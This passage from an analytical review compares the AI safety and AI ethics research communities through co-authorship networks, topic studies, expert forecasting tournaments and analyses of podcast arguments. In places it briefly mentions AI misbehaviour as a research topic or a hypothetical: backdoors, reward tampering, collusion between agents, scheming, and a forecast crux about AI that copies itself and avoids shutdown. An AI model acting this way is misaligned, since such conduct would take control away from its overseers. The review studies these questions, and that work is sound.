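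- In a closed community, that chance is 80%. The reader should raise the estimate only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) = 11%.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence for a claim when their community is closed, but it is not evidence against the claim. The same is true of agreement in an industry whose employees all say its products are safe, and in an academic field that hires only people who distrust that industry.

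The discount applies to claims taken on someone's word, not to arguments or experiments that an outsider can check. Langosco and colleagues' program ran past the coin it was trained to collect, and anyone who doubts what that shows about unintended goals can train another program and move the coin. The argument that a superintelligent system would seek power has no such test yet, so it has to rely more on the judgment of people the existential risk community trained, funded or hired.

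## What papers and co-authorship show

If the AI safety and AI ethics communities are as closed as their critics say, their members should rarely write papers together or discuss each other's work. Researchers can check this with publication records, which show who wrote with whom and about what. The studies below compare AI ethics with AI safety as a whole, which is much broader than the existential risk community.

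### Sorting papers by keyword

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. When tested on papers they had sorted by hand, the keywords matched most of the relevant ones but had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model to check whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

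A paper is still classified by its keywords. Its score is the number of safety matches divided by all matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 3/4 = 0.75. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers were. This is hard to reconcile with a deep divide, since these authors have used the vocabulary of both camps. However, one ethics keyword among dozens of safety keywords is enough to count as mixed, and some keywords are everyday words. "Testing" counts toward safety, for example, and "transparency" toward ethics.

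### Who writes with whom

In a co-authorship network, a link joins two people who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of these links joined people in the same camp, a measure known as homophily. The share was 73.5% for links involving a safety author and 68.2% for links involving an ethics author.

They report that this is well above chance but do not give the chance value. It can be worked out from their percentages, which imply that for every 100 links between two safety authors there are about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the camps. Each link has two ends, and safety authors hold 55.3% of them. If everyone kept the same number of links but chose partners at random, the share of links within a camp would be:

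0.553² + 0.447² = 0.51

The apparently strong preference for one's own camp, 83% against 51%, results partly from how authors are labelled, because a joint paper counts towards both co-authors' scores. A pure safety author cannot have written with a pure ethics author, since their joint paper would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. Every link between the camps must therefore involve someone classed as mixed, and the calculation must have assigned that person to one side. This contradicts Roytburg and Miller's description of the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

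Their second network avoids this problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and each paper's label depends only on its own keywords. In this network, 71.2% of links stay within a camp, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Authors tend to specialize, as they do in most sciences, but nearly three in ten links cross between camps.

### Bridges and distances

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety authors to ethics authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains.

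Roytburg and Miller's own comparison networks weaken this argument. One kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so any remaining concentration had nothing to do with the camps. The top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains. They carried 38.3% in another network, which kept each author's number of collaborators but randomized who they were. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general, and the division into camps adds about five percentage points. Roytburg and Miller also found that the top 1%'s share fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected authors, which they treat as a sign of fragility, but the same happened in both comparison networks.

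The distances between authors are also less striking than the paper's summary suggests. The table gives the share of author pairs linked by a chain of co-authors.

| Maximum length of chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasize the result for five links, where 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so the camps do make a difference. But at the same distance, a safety author and an ethics author are more likely to be connected than two ethics authors are. At seven links, the share of connected pairs from different camps is only one percentage point below the average for pairs within a camp, and the difference is not statistically significant.

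The co-authorship network contains a fairly dense group of safety authors and a looser group of ethics authors, who are about as far from each other as they are from the safety authors. If the divide were deep, the network would contain two tight clusters with few links between them.

### What each field studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. The latest version of their study covers 1,775 ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers come from an earlier collection, as well as from 35 research organizations and some individual researchers.

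Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed specific risks (60 for ethics and 56 for safety) and remedies (79 for ethics and 70 for safety). One of them then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories, once using only the lists for the paper's own field and once using the combined lists. The fields overlap where a paper received a category from the other field's list.

Some risks appear almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers cover racial disparities, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, and decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety papers cover hidden backdoors in models, outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signal, collusion between AI agents, and written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer. For remedies, only ethics papers propose working with the people affected or making institutions more transparent, and only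 safety papers try to trace the circuits inside a language model or monitor its reasoning.

The two fields also share several concerns, although they usually ask different questions about them.

| Shared concern | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can people understand a decision and act on the explanation? | Can developers understand, monitor and control what happens inside a model? |
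| Benchmarks | Do the tests show whether outcomes are fair? | Do the tests reveal weak performance or dangerous abilities? |
| Governance | Who is accountable and liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Data shifts, when real data differ from training data | Does a fair system become unfair? | Does performance get worse? |
| Misuse | Can people use AI for impersonation or give it unethical orders? | Can attackers get around a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data? |

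The fields overlap on remedies too. Both study how to learn what people value and how to build it into a system.

The amount of overlap the study finds depends on how broad its categories are. A paper on explaining why a loan was refused and a paper on the internal workings of a chatbot can both be classed under interpretability, even if neither would help the other's author. Nobody independently checked how the papers were categorized, which matters more for borderline papers like these.

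### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways researchers can deal with the tension between the fields, and see some merit in each. Radical confrontation can expose whose evidence counts as authoritative, but it can turn into personal attacks. Disengagement lets people get on with technical work, though stereotypes of the other field go unchallenged. Compartmentalized coexistence helps groups with different aims form coalitions, but problems that fall between their areas may go unstudied. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor critical bridging, in which researchers work on shared problems while being open about their remaining disagreements.

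To see how common each mode is, they had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
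| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Only 163 fall into the other modes: 72 in coexistence, 59 in bridging and 32 in confrontation. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for example by arguing that fears of losing control of AI are based on abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers mention the other field more often, but usually in passing. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field.

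Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper about blurred images in a robot's camera has little reason to discuss employment discrimination, and it gets the same low scores as a paper whose authors avoid the subject on purpose. There is also no figure for comparable fields. Most papers on heart surgery probably don't discuss medical ethics either, and few people would take that as evidence of a split between surgeons and ethicists.

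The counts for the rarer modes are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where they disagreed and changed their own scores if convinced. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model.

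Papers that engage with the other field discuss values more often than those that don't. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontation papers deal with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. In a bridging paper, researchers might use a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to ask whose values the model should follow. In a confrontation paper, they might doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. No paper in either group works on making models robust to attacks or unusual data, but a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

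Together, the two studies suggest that the fields overlap more in topics than in people. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the other field's lists. Many researchers evidently study the same problems as the other field without discussing its views. Shared topics and shared authors can be compared only loosely, because they have no common scale.

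### Are safety papers becoming more like ethics papers?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar safety and ethics papers were in each year. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and then compared the lists from the two fields. The fields have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved toward the average ethics paper.

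One possible reason is that safety researchers listened to their critics. Bo and colleagues say the field responded to criticism by broadening its scope to include subjects such as technical governance. But both fields may simply have turned to the same new technology. A safety paper about a chatbot will read more like an ethics paper than a safety paper about a robot in a maze would. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention another possibility, that researchers in both fields now use AI tools that make their writing more uniform.

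A larger study gives a reason to doubt that the fields' concerns have converged. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025. The share of safety papers whose abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. Among ethics papers, the share was 78% over the whole period.

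This measure favors the ethics field's idea of harm, because an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk, even human extinction, was recorded as not mentioning harm to people. Still, the result suggests that safety papers can come to resemble ethics papers in subject and wording without including more about the people AI harms today.

Silva and Oduro also describe a problem that both fields have reason to study. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, which are meant to make AI safer, harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers presented the harm as an ethics problem. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

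### Do separate conferences explain the divide?

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship data cannot establish this. Two people may never write together because their values conflict, or because they work in different departments and have never met. The network looks the same in both cases.

Silva and Oduro found that 97% of safety papers appeared at the large conferences on machine learning and language technology, as did 66% of ethics papers. Researchers from the two fields therefore have many chances to meet, so separate conferences can't fully explain the divide between them. They may still not meet, partly because ethics research differs between venues. Almost half of the ethics papers at two of the largest machine learning conferences are about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES more often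 deal with governance, participation and accountability.

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. If sharing a conference is not enough, the writing requirement is probably the more useful part of the proposal. They also suggest shared benchmarks, such as one that tests whether a model both resists attacks and treats groups fairly.

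### What the datasets count as safety

All of these studies define the camps in advance, and other definitions would give other results. *AI safety* (2020), an earlier quantitative survey, treated AI ethics as a branch of AI safety, alongside technical safety and policy. Under that scheme, a link between an ethicist and an engineer would count as collaboration within one field.

Silva and Oduro show how much the definition matters. They counted only research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI as safety, and put ordinary reliability in a separate class. They then found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own dataset and compared the labels:

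- Safety: 27.3%
- Reliability and explanation: 31.0%
- General machine learning: 32.1%
- Ethics: 9.6%

The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled as ethics kept that label. Their broad definition of safety is defensible, and many engineers use one, but it means that they largely measured the distance between ethics researchers and people who make ordinary models more dependable. Those people may have no opinion about superintelligence.

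The safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected have a similar problem because they come partly from large companies such as Google and Meta. They cite *Consistency Models*, by OpenAI researchers, as an example of research on malicious deepfakes, but the paper presents a faster way to generate images. Their method of collecting ethics papers also counts a safety paper presented at FAccT as ethics.

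Even with their narrower definition, Silva and Oduro classed only 28 of 2,182 safety papers as mainly about scheming and deception, control of untrusted models, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. They excluded preprints, workshop papers and company reports, and Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints. Much of the research on catastrophic risk appears in these formats or on forums, so conference papers are a poor guide to how isolated the existential risk community is.

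### Health and impact assessment in publication data

Public health and impact assessment appear in these datasets only as topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list impact assessment among the ethics field's remedies and automated mental health tools among the risks it identifies. None of the three large studies covers the journals where epidemiologists and impact assessors usually publish, so a BMJ article comparing AI companies with tobacco companies would not appear in any of the datasets.

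*AI Ethics in Real Life* reports a smaller analysis, of 282 articles and conference papers on AI ethics from 2009 to 2025. It found rapid growth after 2021 and a shift toward applied subjects, including healthcare, education and management. This suggests that AI ethics is moving into areas where health professionals already work. It does not show whether they helped write the papers, because a computer scientist can write about hospitals without working with a doctor.

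## What expert surveys and argument analysis show

Publication records can show that two researchers never write together, but not what they disagree about. To study these disagreements, some researchers have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, and others have analyzed the arguments people make in public. Most of this work concerns existential risk.

### The persuasion tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on particular dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts from June to October, debated them, and could earn rewards for arguments that made other people's forecasts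 more accurate.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was widest for AI. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap on AI, even though the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

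Some readers of the results suspected that many participants had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them.

### A search for evidence that would change minds

The institute tested both suspicions in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

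For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

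Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well either, because each group could summarize the other's main arguments in much the same terms the other group used.

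The participants then looked for "cruxes", events (mostly by 2030) that would change their estimates if they happened. The table gives each group's median answers for five of them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe estimate if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: catastrophe estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
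| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The METR question was one of the best at bringing the groups together, but learning its answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. This is partly because someone who now estimates the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. They can give at most a 10% chance to new evidence raising their estimate to 1%, since 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. A small average change is still compatible with a large response to strong evidence, and a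 worrying result from METR would multiply the skeptics' median estimate by ten.

AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, which neither group had thought likely by 2030. But the answers in the table suggest that this should change their estimates of extinction risk very little. People who follow AI news may overestimate how much either group can learn about that risk from a striking new ability.

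Both groups could name evidence that would change their minds, which suggests that their disagreement is substantive, but they mostly named different evidence. For each group, the most informative event by 2030 would be a change of mind among people it already trusted. If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the skeptics would not change their views at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers' opinions as a summary of evidence they had not yet seen than showing loyalty to their own side. Either way, a finding endorsed only by alignment researchers would probably not persuade the skeptics.

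### Different clocks and different standards of proof

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.

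Much of the dispute is therefore about speed and whether people will have time to respond. It is also about how hard it would be to kill everyone. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the skeptics' median rose to 1%, still far below the concerned group's 32%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe differences in "worldview". The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave more weight to theory, and started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These are disagreements about what counts as good evidence, rather than differences in the social attitudes that cultural theorists measure. Professional training could produce such disagreements, as Knorr Cetina's work on epistemic cultures would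 suggest.

People can disagree widely about the probability of a disaster and still favor similar policies. One skeptic thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die calls for the same government response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Price similarly argues that a disaster can be improbable and still justify precautions. Others in the skeptical group also called themselves concerned about AI.

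Rosenberg and colleagues chose the project's 22 participants for their disagreement, so the medians don't measure how common each view is. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to its review *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

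| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The superforecasters had expected the first gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts were less wrong about AI's progress, but the institute's results don't show that they are also closer to the truth about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

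The errors still matter to part of the dispute. Skeptics whose argument depends on slow progress have less reason for confidence than they had in 2022, because progress was faster than they expected. But test scores are weak evidence of whether an AI system will have goals its developers did not intend, or whether people could stop it.

### Newer panels, and what they mean by catastrophe

The institute now repeatedly surveys a larger group, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel with 339 experts. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered the second survey were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. These groups do not correspond to the four professional communities.

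In the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to one broad question, the chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

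That fivefold difference came from changing only the forecast of AI's abilities, while the experts' values presumably stayed the same. This is good evidence that beliefs about the pace of progress affect how much risk people see. It doesn't show that the experts would change their priorities, because someone could raise an estimate from 2% to 10% and still think discrimination is more urgent.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists present and possible future harms together. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons (the Delphi method). The experts expected that, if governments and companies took no further measures, the most severe harm over five years would come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks,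 the centralization of power, and false information. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Even with practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

A list like this doesn't divide neatly into ethics and safety concerns. The experts also thought that the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it had the most responsibility to act, and that users and the public were the most vulnerable. AI ethics researchers and most people who worry about extinction could agree with that.

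The high probabilities depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, as a comparison shows.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, skeptics 0.12% |
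| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | Experts 21.5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | Experts 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the threshold of a million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used. Their scale also puts $100 billion in losses on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per life. They acknowledge that the levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind. An economist who expects an expensive market crash and a biologist who expects an epidemic could give the same answer. Two people citing these surveys may think they disagree about AI when they mean different things by "catastrophe".

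The wording of a question can mislead in other ways. In November 2025, after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected, the institute corrected how it presented a result about AI progress. It had reported the answers as the chances of different scenarios, but the question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, argues against using single probabilities for AI risk. If a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, while someone who counts every possible star will say 4/6. Both have reasoned correctly from the same information. CSET recommends reporting both numbers because most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather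 than chance. This could explain some of the gap between a skeptic and a concerned expert, if the skeptic counts only demonstrated dangers and the expert counts every danger that nobody has ruled out.

### Do experts worry less because they know less?

Some people in the existential risk community think skeptical AI researchers haven't learned the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this by surveying 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Field asked how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's term for a tendency to gain resources and resist correction.

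Of those surveyed, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew nothing about it beyond the term. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but that cannot be right if the remaining 37% knew at least a little about it. The least worried participants tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

However, 43% of participants knew equally little about empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory, so not knowing a term is weak evidence that someone cannot judge AI. Although 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

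Field found that opinions tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool usually thought that someone could switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

The link between familiarity and worry has at least three possible explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worry. People who are already worried may seek out the arguments. Or something else may lead to both, such as joining a community that teaches the vocabulary and attracts people who share the worry. Field's sample makes this last explanation hard to rule out. At most about ten participants were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. They probably applied because they were concerned about AI, and would have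 learned the terms there if they did not already know them. A few such people could produce much of the correlation. The response rate was also 10%, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

Researchers would learn more from teaching the arguments to randomly chosen people. Field had participants read a randomly assigned passage about AI, but a few minutes of reading is far less exposure than years of professional experience. The adversarial collaboration was a stronger test, although it wasn't randomized. Its skeptics read about AI risk, questioned experts and spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, but they were almost as skeptical at the end. Lack of knowledge is therefore not the main reason people like them are skeptical.

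### Five kinds of premise

Estimates and survey answers show that people disagree, but give only limited evidence of where their arguments diverge. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those points in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often discuss AI for two or three hours. The study, revised in September 2026, covers nearly all the episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Koçak and colleagues had language models summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then identify the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions.

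They sorted premises into five types.

| Type | What it states | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What is or was the case | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs forever |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Cause | How one thing leads to another | Gradual progress lets developers add safeguards as they go |
| Definition | What a term covers or what something amounts to | Permanent control of superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine |
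| Value | What is good or bad | Human company is better than a chatbot's |

People often leave premises unstated, especially those about values. Someone who argues that AI might kill everyone rarely adds that this would be bad. The models therefore also inferred the unstated premises an argument needed, including 42.5% of the value premises.

The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic, even if the guests who held them had never met. If one person could not consistently hold both conclusions, the models searched for the exact claims in conflict. A conflict was a "root" if it would remain after the guests had settled their other disagreements, and "derivative" if it would disappear once they settled a root.

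One example sets the AI researcher Yann LeCun against Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks developers can manage catastrophic risks by improving AI gradually, as engineers made jet engines safer over decades. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven conflicts between them, three of which were roots:

- **A forecast:** whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
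- **A cause:** whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones before the damage became permanent.
- **A fact:** whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to risks that allow no second chance.

The other four depended on the forecast. For example, if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about the pace of AI's development, they should also agree about whether developers can add safeguards step by step. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable, so they have no conflict of values here.

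Sorting conflicts this way involves judgment. Another reader might count the causal and factual roots as one, because both rest on Yampolskiy's premise that people would get no second chance. Calling the second root factual is also debatable, because whether the past is a good guide to superintelligence is partly a forecast.

### Where the arguments part

Koçak and colleagues made thousands of such comparisons in three debates: existential risk, jobs, and AI's effect on human relationships. The table shows how the roots divided among the types of premise. The figures in brackets are the shares we would expect if people were equally likely to disagree about every premise. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

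| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values and definitions | 15.2% (22.1%) | 6.9% (18.3%) | 40.1% (29.7%) |

In the existential risk debate, causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Values alone made up 11.1%, less than their 16.6% share of the premises. Guests relied heavily on facts but seldom disagreed about them. More often, they agreed on the facts about today's AI but disagreed about what it will become.

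The thousands of comparisons reuse just 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic arguments on existential risk, so one unusual argument could affect many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the arguments. The debate still showed an excess of causes and forecasts and a shortage of values.

The main arguments on each side resemble Field's two clusters. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists most often argued that nobody has a credible way to build such a system soon, and several added that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals. Because a survey of researchers and an analysis of podcast guests found similar divisions, those divisions are less likely to be an artifact of either method.

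In the companionship debate, the largest group of root disagreements was still about causes, but guests also disagreed about what a good relationship is and whether a chatbot can be part of one. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued on the podcast that a chatbot can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this but objected that human relationships are preferable, and more data on loneliness would not settle that objection.

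The evidence for this contrast between the debates is only suggestive. Across all conflicts, not only the root ones, values came up 7.8 percentage points more often than their share of premises would predict, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 points below to 20.6 above. The excess for definitions, 3.7 points, could also be due to chance. The companionship debate included only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Only 26% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk, so people on opposite sides were often making different points.

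### What this means for the role of worldviews

Disagreements about extinction risk from AI are mostly about how AI will develop and whether anyone can control it. This contradicts the simplest form of cultural theory, which predicts that disagreement comes mainly from values.

Kahan's version is still possible, because it allows people to argue about facts while their values shape which facts they believe. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both be sincere about the pace of progress and still have unconsciously chosen forecasts that fit in with their peers' views. The behavior of participants in the adversarial collaboration is some evidence against this. Some lowered their estimates when governments responded to AI, and the skeptics said in advance which test results would make them ten times as worried. People who were only defending an identity would have less reason to make such a commitment,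 but nobody yet knows whether the skeptics would become as worried as they said.

Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that moral conflict is not the main cause. This support is weaker than it seems, because the participants were estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and values have little bearing on that question. If Rosenberg and colleagues had asked how much money to move from work on discrimination to preventing extinction, they might have found a moral conflict.

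The podcast study has a similar limitation because it compared only conclusions about the same topic, while the dispute between AI ethics researchers and the existential risk community is largely about which topic should take priority. In one comparison, the economist Paul Krugman argued that automation is no worse a threat than earlier changes, while the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that talk of aligning AGI distracts from problems such as lost jobs. The models first marked the pair as a disagreement, then found no conflicting premises, because Krugman's argument was about the pace of automation and Ng's was about which problems deserve attention. The method can therefore miss disagreements about priorities, where values are most likely to matter.

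### Guests, models and stated reasons

Lex Fridman's guests do not represent the four professional communities. He invites prominent people who can talk at length, many of them scientists, founders and executives, and the format suits people who enjoy arguing about technology. He is unlikely to invite an official who assesses benefit software. The results describe a prominent part of the public debate, and applying them to epidemiologists or impact assessors would be guesswork.

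Language models also did nearly all the coding. Two models worked separately on each task, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked the results for 30 guest summaries and accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation. This suggests that the models extracted arguments well, but the students did not check whether the models had correctly labeled conflicts as causal or moral, or as roots, and the percentages depend on those labels. The students also worked from model-written summaries, so they could not catch anything the summaries had left out or distorted.

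People's stated reasons for a belief may differ from what led them to it. A guest who first became worried through friends may later learn the best arguments and give only those on air. An executive may sincerely believe AI is controllable and also have a commercial reason to say so. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, and in Field's survey, people from industry agreed far more than safety researchers that catastrophic risks are overstated. Their employers may have influenced them, or they may have taken those jobs because they were already optimistic. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds a belief.

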